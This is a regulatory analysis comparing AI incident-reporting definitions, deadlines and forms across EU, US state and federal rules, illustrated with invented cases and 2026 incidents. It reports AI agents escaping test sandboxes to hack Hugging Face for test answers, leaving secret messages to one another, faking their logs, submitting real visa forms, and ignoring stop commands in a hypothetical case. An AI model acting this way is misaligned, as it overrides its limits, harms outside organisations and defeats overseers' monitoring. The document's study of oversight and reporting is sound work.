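An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. Suppose an agent deletes a company's customer database. If it was following a hacker's command hidden in a web page, the guidance treats the deletion as instructed, and an ordinary cybersecurity report fits better. If the agent decided by itself that deleting the database was the quickest way to finish its task, the deletion is a control incident. This distinction helps researchers separate failures of the agent from attacks on it, but the damage looks the same from outside, and the company may need weeks to find out which occurred.

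The guidance also covers an "SI control near-miss", an event that didn't become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A near miss usually means an event that almost caused harm. If an agent breaks out of a test environment and harms nobody, that is a near miss in the usual sense but a full incident under the federal guidance.

### Five points of comparison

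The table sets the definitions side by side. The three state laws share a column because they agree on all five points.

| | EU AI Act (binding) | EU code of practice (voluntary) | California, New York and Illinois (binding) | Federal guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must harm have occurred? | Yes, except for a widespread infringement that is likely to cause harm | Yes, but a serious cybersecurity breach is enough by itself | Yes, except for deception | No |
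| How severe? | Death, serious harm, serious and irreversible disruption, or a breach of fundamental rights law | As in the Act, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Any bodily injury after a weights breach or loss of control; otherwise more than 50 people or $1 billion | The agent's action must be "significant" |
| What causal link? | Direct or indirect; a reasonable likelihood is enough | Reasonable suspicion that the model was a cause | The weights breach or loss of control must cause the injury; for a catastrophe, the model must contribute materially | None to any harm, but the agent must have acted without instruction |
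| Training, testing and internal use? | Uncertain before a model is on the market | Uncertain for the same reason | Yes, apart from tests designed to elicit deception | Yes, mainly training and testing |
| Near misses? | No | No | Only some cases of deception | Yes |

The report forms in all three states must record whether an incident was associated with internal use, although critics often say the state laws miss what happens inside laboratories. The laws also count anyone who has started to train a large enough model as a frontier developer, so a company can owe a report before it has released anything. Most internal events are still not reportable, because the laws require an injury, a catastrophe or a particular kind of deception.

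### Four cases

The following cases are invented. In each one, the developer that trained the model is subject to all these rules and already sells the model in Europe.

- **Stolen weights:** thieves copy the model's weights from the developer's servers. Nobody suffers an injury.
- **Break-in during a test:** the developer is testing an agent's hacking skills in a closed environment. The agent finds a way out, enters an outside company's systems and reads some files that contain no personal data.
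- **Chatbot and one death:** a man asks a general-purpose chatbot about his chest pain. It tells him he has indigestion, so he stays at home and dies of a heart attack.
- **Blocked command:** an agent that runs equipment at a chemical plant decides by itself to open a valve beyond its safe limit. A safeguard blocks the command.

| Case | EU AI Act (binding) | EU code of practice (voluntary) | California, New York and Illinois (binding) | Federal guidance (voluntary) |
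|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Probably not | Yes, within 5 days | No | No |
| Break-in during a test | Probably not | Yes, within 5 days if the breach is serious | No, unless the agent also deceived its developer | Yes, as a control incident |
| Chatbot and one death | Yes, if a causal link is reasonably likely | Yes, within 10 days | No | Probably not |
| Blocked command | No | No | No, unless the agent also deceived its developer | Yes, as a near miss |

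These verdicts are interpretations of the texts, and a regulator or court could disagree with some of them. The death is the only one of the four events that binding law clearly requires the developer to report, and only in the EU.

#### Stolen weights

Under the state laws, a theft of model weights isn't reportable until it results in death or bodily injury. The billion-dollar threshold doesn't cover the theft, however much the model cost to train, because it applies to damage involving a frontier model's actions, not a human thief's. If the thieves later use the model to plan an attack and someone gets hurt, the developer will have to report the theft, but too late to warn anyone.

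The Act's definition could cover the theft of a model's weights only if the theft is "serious harm to property". The developer still has a copy of the weights and has lost only exclusive control of them, and the Act doesn't specify whether that loss counts. The code has a category for cybersecurity breaches, so signatories clearly have to report the theft, but a developer that hasn't signed could argue that it doesn't have to.

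The federal guidance treats this as an ordinary cybersecurity incident because the AI system was the target. If the agent had copied its own weights to an outside server without being told to, that would be a control incident.

#### Break-in during a test

The break-in fits the federal definition well, since the agent left the limits of its test without being told to. But if an engineer accidentally listed the outside company as a target, the developer could argue that it had instructed the attack. The agencies' examples of control incidents include exploiting a weakness that human error introduced, so an agent that leaves a poorly secured test without being told to still meets the definition.

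In the EU, the answer depends mainly on what the files contained. If they had included patients' medical records, the break-in might have breached laws that protect fundamental rights. If they did not, it is hard to show that the break-in led to any of the Act's four results. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, reached a similar conclusion about agents that had posted messages on a disused public wiki. He thought that only harm to property was arguable, and that it was well short of serious.

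The break-in would not meet the state laws' harm thresholds, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. It could still be reportable as deception if the agent hid it from the developer's monitors in a way that demonstrated much greater catastrophic risk. The exception for evaluations might not apply, because this evaluation tested hacking and was not designed to elicit deception. According to GovAI, California officials concluded that the Hugging Face breach, a similar real incident, did not meet their state's threshold.

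#### Chatbot and one death

Whether the death is reportable under the EU rules depends on the word "indirectly". The man might have stayed at home without the chatbot's advice, and nobody can tell from the logs. But the developer only needs to find it reasonably likely that the advice contributed to his death. Under the code, it then has to report within ten days of learning that its model was involved. It may never learn this unless his family finds the conversation and contacts the company.

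The state laws cover a single death only if it follows a weights breach or a loss of control. "Loss of control" more naturally describes a model that people can no longer direct or stop, though a family's lawyer could argue that a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice is out of its developer's control. The federal definition doesn't fit much better, because the chatbot answered the man's question wrongly but took no action outside its task.

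#### Blocked command

Nothing happened at the plant, so the Act doesn't apply. The state laws' 24-hour duty covers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only when "a critical safety incident" poses that risk. A danger that isn't already one of the four kinds of incident doesn't trigger the duty, even if it nearly killed someone.

The federal guidance treats the blocked command as a near miss. If the agent had first switched off the alarm that protects the valve, that step alone could count as a control incident, even though the valve stayed shut. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but operators such as the chemical plant can follow it too.

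### The case for wider triggers

In GovAI's September 2026 brief, Zaheed Kara recommends that mandatory reporting cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, as well as near misses. He points out that the public learned of recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. He infers that these laws have important gaps.

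The inference is somewhat hasty. State laws keep incident reports confidential, so a developer could have filed one without the public hearing about it. The California officials' conclusion about Hugging Face is better evidence, because it shows that a major breach could fall outside a law written for the most capable models.

Kara's proposal on near misses would change more in the United States than Kara's other proposal on triggers, which would cover training and internal use. State law already applies during those phases, so adding them to the text would achieve little if developers still had to wait for an injury. In the EU, however, a clear rule for unreleased models would remove real doubt about whether they are covered.

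Other industries offer some support for near-miss reporting. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk fields routinely use near misses to detect problems, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. An AI developer can learn more from a blocked action than from many accidents because it usually has the agent's full record, and it can do so without anyone being harmed.

Kara's other five recommendations concern what happens around a report:

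- independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- more reliable attribution, so that investigators can tell whose agent did what
- rules on which data developers must preserve
- trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly
- mandatory plans to fix failures, with checks that companies carry them out and share the lessons

#### Harm from several systems or several events

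Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the EU's guidance to cover harm that emerges when AI systems interact and harm that builds up over many events. One of their examples is the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading systems that may each have been working as intended reacted to one another, and the value of shares briefly fell by nearly a trillion dollars.

The Act's wording partly supports their criticism. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of "an AI system", in the singular, whereas the OECD's definition of an AI incident covers "one or more AI systems" and a "series of events". But the Act also includes harm that a system causes indirectly, so it could be read to cover a chain of several systems. The Commission could make that reading explicit in its final guidance without changing the law.

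Their criticism applies even more strongly to the American state laws, which they don't discuss. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 people or $1 billion "arising from a single incident". If the same flaw causes three separate accidents that each kill 20 people, none of them passes the threshold, even though 60 people have died. The federal guidance does expressly cover "one or more" agents.

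Another of their examples is less convincing because it falls under the rules for general-purpose models, while the draft guidance covers only high-risk systems. Attackers used Anthropic's Claude to run a large hacking campaign by splitting it into tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue that this wouldn't clearly be reportable under the draft guidance. They may be right, but under the code of practice for general-purpose models, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable no matter how many steps led to it.

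A broader definition also wouldn't ensure that anyone filed a report. When pricing programs push each other's prices up, as in Germany's fuel market, only someone who watches the whole market, such as a competition authority, is likely to notice. For this kind of harm, providers' duty to report needs to be combined with monitoring by authorities and a way for outsiders to report.

### The case against

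Wider reporting triggers would give developers more work. In SB 53, the California Legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A company with 30 employees may have nobody to spare to write up every blocked command.

Much of this burden is avoidable, though. Lawmakers could limit near-miss reports to large developers, which already have heavier duties under SB 53. These companies should also have much of the information they would need. According to act legal, the Commission considers it essential that providers track and document relevant information before a serious incident occurs, because evidence of what led to the incident is easily lost. The extra work would mostly be deciding which events matter and describing them.

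The volume of reports is a harder problem. In the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, harmless incidents outnumbered harmful ones by more than four to one. AI agents work much faster than nurses, and a safeguard might block thousands of their actions in a day. Sidhu and colleagues say developers' own monitoring systems already produce many alerts that people have to check. If companies passed all of these on, a small office like the federal centre that receives voluntary reports could easily miss an important one.

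But authorities don't need to hear about every near miss immediately. A law could require a prompt report when an agent gets past a safeguard and a periodic summary of the attempts that safeguards stopped. The three states already require large developers to send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so they could require those summaries to include near misses. A summary would arrive too late to stop an emergency, but it could show that one kind of attempt was becoming more common.

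Another problem is that nobody can directly observe a near miss. An official can confirm that a patient died, but calling an event a near miss requires judging what would have happened if the safeguard had failed. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between incidents and near misses as an open problem. A company that doesn't want to report can nearly always argue that the danger was remote, and a regulator would find it hard to prove otherwise.

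Current law has this weakness too, since nobody has a standard test for "materially increased catastrophic risk". Lawmakers could avoid much of it by listing events that leave a trace in the logs, such as an agent leaving its test environment, using a password that nobody gave it, disabling a monitor or copying its own weights. Two engineers looking at the same logs would usually agree on whether one of these events had happened. The list would need regular revision to stay up to date, and probably a general clause to cover failures that nobody had thought of.

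Developers may also fear that a near-miss report will be used against them. After an accident, outsiders often know that something went wrong, but a near-miss report may reveal a failure that would otherwise have stayed secret. The Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing offers limited comfort, and the law firm act legal doubts that the principle will hold in practice. The legal protection that Kara wants regulators to try would address this fear more directly. It would have to be narrow enough that a company couldn't repeatedly report the same near miss, fix nothing and still claim protection when the same failure later killed someone.

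## What happened when the incidents of 2026 met these rules?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California officials said the breach fell below their state's reporting threshold. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the breach, but commentators disagree about whether EU law required it to. In three other cases that year, AI agents acted without permission on the systems of Australia's Medicare scheme, two American public bodies and three companies. The public learned of each case weeks or months after it happened.

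### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, so it had switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop them. The models were supposed to work in closed environments without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got out through flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages. They then attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

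Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but it didn't know which model they ran on.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | That team |
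| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity had crashed the package server | The leaders of the response, who didn't know about the message board |
| 9–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion and said it had told law enforcement | The public, but not whose agents they were |
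| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity | OpenAI's security team |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected that activity to Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement | Hugging Face and the public |
| By 31 July | OpenAI briefed the European Commission | The Commission |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its full technical report | The public |

For about a week, Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done but not whose agents were responsible, while OpenAI could identify the agents but hadn't realised where they had gone. Hugging Face's technical timeline later listed roughly 17,600 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Mondaq's legal note *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that the victim's duty to report a data breach is the same whether the attacker is a person or an agent,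 so a victim may have to report before anyone knows whose agent it was.

Most of the delay came before OpenAI made the connection. It disclosed the breach publicly about a day later, faster than the American state laws or the EU's code of practice would require for such a breach.

The late-May observation matters most for reporting because it shows that an agent had already breached its limits about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. That breach would probably count as a control incident under the federal guidance published that October. But the people handling the July outage didn't know about the message board. A reporting law can't make a company disclose what its managers haven't heard, though it could give them a reason to insist that their teams report such incidents to them.

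Outsiders can't easily check what OpenAI knew in May. The company let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate independently, but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. The public therefore depends mostly on the company's account of the weeks when an early warning would have been most useful.

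### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require an injury or a catastrophe of the size set by law. The agents took credentials and some private data, and Hugging Face had to rebuild some of its servers, but nobody has reported an injury or a catastrophe that large.

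The fourth kind, deception of the developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, is harder to dismiss. Mission Local reports that METR's investigators found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which would be hard to reconcile with a claim that it revealed no additional risk. But someone would have to show that the agents faked the logs to fool OpenAI.

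The test setting may not exempt the incident from SB 53. The act excludes only deception in tests designed to elicit it, and OpenAI was testing hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, as expressly covering the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, has announced an investigation into the breach. He could still interpret the deception category differently from Snow, or rely on other laws instead.

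State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. He was running for Congress when he made the claim. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required annual outside audits. An auditor might have asked about the warning signs in May, but an annual audit could also have come too late.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it now wants California to strengthen SB 53, which none of the summer's breakouts triggered. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition as SB 53, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

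### Why OpenAI told the AI Office

OpenAI had briefed the Commission by 31 July, according to a Reuters story in The Financial Express. The Commission gained the power to fine model developers two days later, so the immediate threat of a fine doesn't explain OpenAI's decision to brief it.

The EU's code of practice is a more likely reason. As a signatory, OpenAI had five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the deadline was 25 July if the count began when it made the connection on 20 July. The briefing could have come before or after that deadline, and it may not have been the formal report that the code requires.

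OpenAI also reported a smaller event, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and filled it with messages. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a serious incident report about this, but didn't disclose when the report arrived or which article it came under. Hennis doubts that the event met the AI Act's definition of a serious incident (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026).

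Hennis offers two reasons why a company might report anyway. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes reporting less risky. OpenAI had also just said publicly that it needed to disclose more, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. He infers both reasons from the circumstances, and they could also explain why OpenAI told the AI Office about Hugging Face.

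Hennis also points out that the code uses near misses in a way the Act doesn't. A company that signs must reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable, and it must draw on near misses when it identifies new risks. Signatories therefore have to track near misses even though they don't have to report them. The message board that OpenAI's team saw in May seems to be the kind of warning these measures are meant to detect.

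### Did EU law require the report?

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite this article when they suggest that the Act arguably didn't cover the breach, although Bastians and Herbosch conclude that it did.

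The disagreement is partly about harm. Fischer and Presta find that none of the four results in the Act's definition occurred. Nobody died or fell ill, critical infrastructure kept running, and they see neither a breach of fundamental rights nor serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but only in non-binding guidelines.

The argument that the incident was reportable on fundamental rights grounds is stronger than this summary suggests. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data. If it included personal data about people in the EU, the intrusion may have breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. On 16 July Hugging Face was still checking whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data. A developer could face the same uncertainty whenever its agent breaks into another company, because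 it is usually the victim who can tell what was in the files.

The other dispute is whether the Act applies to tests. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Experts consider the Act inapplicable here because of this exemption, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German article relaying reporting by Euronews. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test and the escape affects the EU market.

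The official's view makes practical sense, because a hospital or bank attacked by an agent suffers the same damage whether or not the model is for sale. But the exemption's wording gives developers a serious argument. That argument is weaker here because two kinds of model took part. An internal research model led the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol separately from the "pre-release model". If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, the exemption would be much harder to apply to its part in the breach.

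It was doubtful that the wording of the Act alone created a duty to report. OpenAI's promise under the code was clearer, but voluntary. The legal case depends on facts that may be absent in future incidents, such as the private data and the role of a second model. Bastians and Herbosch's worry about those incidents therefore seems justified, even if they are right about this one.

#### What the Commission did next

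By late August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, calls this the Commission's first regulatory move under the AI Act. The Commission later found what OpenAI and Anthropic had told it about their incidents insufficient and demanded more information, including on security, outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models.

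Fischer and Presta describe this as an investigation, but Hardwareluxx reports that the Commission had so far only asked for information and had not found a violation. It is unclear whether the Commission sent ordinary requests or formal decisions.

These requests make the dispute over the definition less important, but only once the Commission knows about an incident. It can then question a model developer even if the event doesn't count as serious. California's Office of Emergency Services can't, so an incident below the state's threshold may get no follow-up.

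### Three cases of delay

#### Australia's Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

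TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, puts the time from breach to notice at 84 days. The breach must therefore have gone undetected for about eight weeks. Fortune was covering the story by 23 September, so the breach would have happened by about 1 July and been discovered by late August.

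The EU's code of practice deals with OpenAI's reason for waiting by calling for a short first report and regular updates. It can't solve the other problem, which was where to send the email, because a law that names a recipient in one country doesn't identify the right contact in another.

#### Anthropic's visa applications and police tip

Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems, according to Hoefer.

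Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and made it public in early October, which led the White House to demand immediate disclosure of such incidents. The applications caused no harm that would trigger a report in the EU or California. Hoefer thinks they closely resemble the control incidents in the federal guidance, because the model left its practice environment without anyone attacking it or telling it to leave.

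Another Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. The tip went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar, which means Anthropic noticed it on about 28 September. The company told the police in early October, and the story was public by 9 October. The police criticised what they called a delay of roughly two months.

#### Gemini's three intrusions

In May, Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. TechRadar reports that Google took about four months to confirm this. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Both figures can be right if the two months are counted from when Google learned of the intrusions, probably in July.

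An outside tester may be the first to see that an agent has escaped. Article 55 and the three American state laws put the duty to report on the model's developer, so the tester may know about an incident for weeks without having to report it to anyone. The voluntary federal guidance does cover organisations that test agents.

#### How long each step took

In the table, "detection" means the developer noticed the incident, and "notice" means it told the organisation affected. The figures for Hugging Face count from the first hostile action on 9 July, not from the signs in May. A dash marks an interval that the accounts by Hoefer, TechRadar, and Fischer and Presta don't establish.

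| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Event to notice | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 10 days | 2 days | 12 days | 7 days by the victim; 12 days by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | About 8 weeks | About a month | 84 days | At least 84 days |
| Visa applications | – | – | – | 4 to 5 months for May; 1 to 2 months for August |
| Police tip | 72 days | Less than 2 weeks | About 11 weeks | About 12 weeks |
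| Gemini intrusions | About 2 months | – | – | About 4 months |

Legal deadlines usually run from discovery, so they can shorten only the wait between discovery and notice. A strict 72-hour limit would have saved Australia almost four weeks. It would have saved the Philadelphia police at most a week or so out of about eleven, and better monitoring would have helped them more.

Even a prompt report under these laws might not reach the victim. Article 55 and SB 53 specify which authority developers must inform, but they don't require developers to warn the organisation their agent broke into. Australia's government was both the victim and an authority, but most companies aren't authorities, so they depend on the developer choosing to warn them or on an official passing the warning on.

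Victims who are notified late can also lose evidence. Organisations typically keep their security logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. In the Medicare case, an organisation with that policy would have had six days left to save the relevant logs. If the three companies that Gemini hacked learned of it only when Google disclosed it publicly, they may already have deleted the records of what it did. The developer would still have a log of the agent's commands, but often only the victim's records can show what those commands changed.

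### How much can these cases show?

The Hugging Face breach is enough to show that California's threshold can miss an important event, unless the attorney general decides that the deception category applies. Companies also sometimes report without a clear legal duty, as OpenAI did with the German wiki, but these cases can't show how often other companies stay silent in the same position.

They also don't show how common such incidents are. TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, and its author's own tally is over 80. About half the incidents reached an outside party. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, mentions an account that puts the number in the tens of thousands. Totals can differ this much because one person may count every forbidden action while another counts only whole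 episodes.

Which incidents are known also depends on which developers looked for them. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three intrusions into other organisations, Hardwareluxx reports. A developer that did no such review would have had nothing to disclose and would have looked safer. In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, KQED similarly pointed out that the other developers' silence didn't mean they had had none.

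It is too early to judge whether the laws changed anyone's behaviour. Several rules were new or not yet in force, and SB 53 seems not to have applied to these events. State assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

The delays in the table are probably shorter than the true average, because the table includes only incidents that someone found and made public. If an agent entered a company's systems in May and nobody has noticed yet, that incident would have a longer delay than any of these, but it would be missing from the table.

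## Can one report serve several authorities?

A developer can write one account of an AI incident and reuse most of it for the EU, California and New York, but it has to file separately with each. The official forms all cover what happened and when, but they differ on how to describe the harm, how much to explain about the cause, and whether the company must argue that the law applies to the event.

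California, New York and Illinois have equivalence clauses, under which meeting one reporting duty counts as meeting another. The clauses apply only to federal rules, and federal law imposes no general duty to report AI incidents. The EU is negotiating a simpler way to report cyber incidents and data breaches, but the proposal leaves out AI incidents.

### The OECD's 29 criteria

The OECD released its common reporting framework in February 2025 so that governments could collect the same facts in the same form. Perset and colleagues drew on the AI Incident Database and on the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal of product recalls, and its AI Incidents Monitor. They found 88 candidate criteria and kept 29.

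Ten of the 29 criteria, including the country and industry where the incident happened, qualified because they appear in at least three of the four sources. The other 19 qualified because they add important details that those ten miss, such as who is submitting the report.

| Group | Candidates | Kept | What the kept criteria cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 14 | 9 | Title, description, the AI system's link to the incident, submitter, date, country, evidence, name and version of the system, organisation behind it |
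| Harm | 17 | 4 | Severity, type, amount, whether someone used the system wrongly |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | Who was affected, human rights, the OECD's AI principles |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | Industry, business function, critical infrastructure, how widely the system is in use |
| Data | 10 | 1 | Whether the training data played a part |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | Whether the model played a part, usage rights, interaction between several systems |
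| Task and output | 5 | 2 | The system's task and its level of autonomy |
| Other | 6 | 3 | Action taken, steps to reproduce the incident, anything else |

The biggest cuts were to technical detail, where 25 candidates about data and models were reduced to four. That makes sense for a form that anyone should be able to fill in, because a patient or a journalist won't know how a developer trained its model.

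Only seven criteria are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the system's name and version, and the organisation that made or used it are optional, although these are the facts an official most needs to tell whether two reports describe the same failure. Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more fields mandatory. An authority that receives reports from developers could reasonably require all four, since a developer can usually supply them.

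#### Who uses it

No national reporting scheme appears to have adopted the 29 criteria as its reporting form. Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test the criteria but don't name one that has agreed to. The OECD planned to test them in its AI Incidents Monitor by taking submissions from the public and tagging press stories with the same criteria.

The EU has come closest to adopting the OECD framework. In its draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission wrote that its incident monitoring "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible". American agencies are further behind. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and their recommendations included common formats for documenting and reporting incidents, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. This suggests that the agencies do not yet share a format.

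This may be partly because few countries have a reporting scheme that could use the criteria. According to *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), AI incident reporting in most jurisdictions lacks legal mandates, standard categories and systematic procedures.

### Which facts carry over from one form to another

The European Commission has written two forms. One, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), is a draft for use under Article 73. Few companies will need it before December 2027.

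The other form, for general-purpose models, follows nine items listed in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary code of practice. A signatory puts the first seven in its initial report and can later add the last two, the root cause and any related patterns.

California's SB 53 requires the state's incident reporting form to cover only four items, which Counsel Stack, a legal website, reproduces. The California column below shows this legal minimum. Reports go through a secure portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

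| Information | OECD framework (guidance) | EU form for high-risk systems (draft) | EU code of practice for models (voluntary) | California (binding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Description | Description, effects and likely cause | Chain of events | Short, plain statement |
| When | First known occurrence | Start, end, detection, and when the company knew it was reportable | Start and end | Date |
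| Which system | Name and version | Name, software version, EU registration number and more | The model involved | – |
| Harm | Type, from a list | Type, from a different list | The harm and who suffered it | – |
| Severity | Five levels, from hazard to disaster | – | – | – |
| Why the event is reportable | – | Type of serious incident | – | Reasons it qualifies |
| Cause | The AI system's link to the incident | Root cause, in the final report | Root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs | – |
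| Response | Action taken | Action taken and further investigation planned | Action taken or planned | – |
| Internal use of the model | – | – | – | Yes or no |
| Reports under other laws | – | Recipient and law | – | – |
| Near misses | Yes, as a hazard | – | Patterns linked to the incident | – |

A company can easily reuse the description and date from a detailed report in a shorter one, for example by cutting its EU report down to a paragraph for California. An official with only that paragraph couldn't reconstruct the EU report, because California's act doesn't require the name of the model, the cause or the response.

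#### Facts that need translation

Harm is harder to carry over from one report to another because each list divides it differently. The OECD has separate boxes for psychological and reputational harm. On the EU's draft form, which has neither, a company would have to report psychological harm under "harm to a person's health" and would have no obvious box for reputational harm. The OECD's human rights box is also broader than the EU's, which covers only breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights.

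The cause of an incident is easier to reuse across reports. The OECD lists six ways an AI system can be linked to an incident and sorts them into direct and indirect. The link is direct if the system is the main cause, contributes to the incident or fails to act. It is indirect if, for example, a doctor relies too heavily on a diagnostic tool's bad advice. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly", so an official applying it could use either kind of link.

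The reasons California requires are the hardest part to copy from another report. A company reporting a death to the EU only has to tick a box for death, but in California it has to explain why the death belongs to one of four kinds of incident, for instance because the company lost control of the model. That explanation is a legal argument, so the company's lawyers will probably write it from scratch.

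#### Facts with no counterpart

Some fields appear on only one form. Developers reporting to California state whether the incident involved a model they were using internally. The nearest OECD criterion is the business function, which includes research and development. Signatories of the EU's code recommend what the authorities should do, which could be the most useful part of the report if the danger is continuing.

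The draft EU form looks like an adaptation of a form for physical products. It has fields for serial and batch numbers, and one field still uses the word "manufacturer" where the AI Act uses "provider". It has no field for the OECD's question about whether several AI systems interacted, which is one of the gaps critics found in the draft guidance.

The forms also lack a shared reference number. The draft EU form has space for a company to name another authority it has told and the law it reported under, but not for that authority's case number. To find the matching report, an official would have to phone the other authority and describe the event.

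Some of the forms also have no field for whether a report is the first or a correction. The draft form for high-risk systems has one, with five options. The form for general-purpose models seems not to, since act legal writes that "one would expect" such a field, given that the code requires reports in stages. The OECD's framework doesn't have one either.

### One accident and six filings

The following accident is hypothetical. A Californian developer has signed the EU's code of practice and sells its model in Europe and New York. A Belgian firm uses the model in an agent that runs refrigeration in cold-storage warehouses. At a warehouse in Antwerp, the agent ignores commands to stop, locks the operators out and releases ammonia, which kills a technician.

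The firm phones the developer at 9 a.m. California time on Monday 1 March 2027, which is day 0. Within minutes, the developer confirms from its logs that its model gave the commands. The same agent is running a warehouse in Ghent, where the staff can't stop it either.

| Deadline in 2027 | Filing | Recipient | What the developer knows by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | Warning of imminent danger under California's 24-hour rule | A suitable authority, probably the Belgian emergency services | One person is dead, and the Ghent warehouse is in danger |
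| Day 3: Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York report | New York State | Which version of the model was running; engineers suspect a faulty sensor |
| Day 10: Thursday 11 March | Initial EU report | The AI Office and, as applicable, the Belgian authority | The sensor worked; the trouble began after an update to the model |
| Day 15: Tuesday 16 March | California report | Office of Emergency Services | Tests show that the updated model treats a stop command as an error to work around |
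| Day 38: Thursday 8 April | EU update, four weeks after the initial report | As on day 10 | Which other customers have the update; a fix is in testing |
| Day 113: Tuesday 22 June | Final EU report, 60 days after the developer resolves the incident on 23 April | As on day 10 | The full root cause, and whether the fix works |

The calendar covers only the AI rules, so it leaves out any reports the warehouse must file under Belgian workplace law. Article 73 adds no reports this early. If the developer were also subject to Illinois law, it would have to report to two more offices there on the same timetable as New York's.

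New York gets the least reliable report because it sets the shortest deadline for a full account. Unless the developer corrects that report, officials there will keep believing that a sensor failed, even though officials in Brussels know it didn't. California's report could be much more accurate, but the developer could omit the cause.

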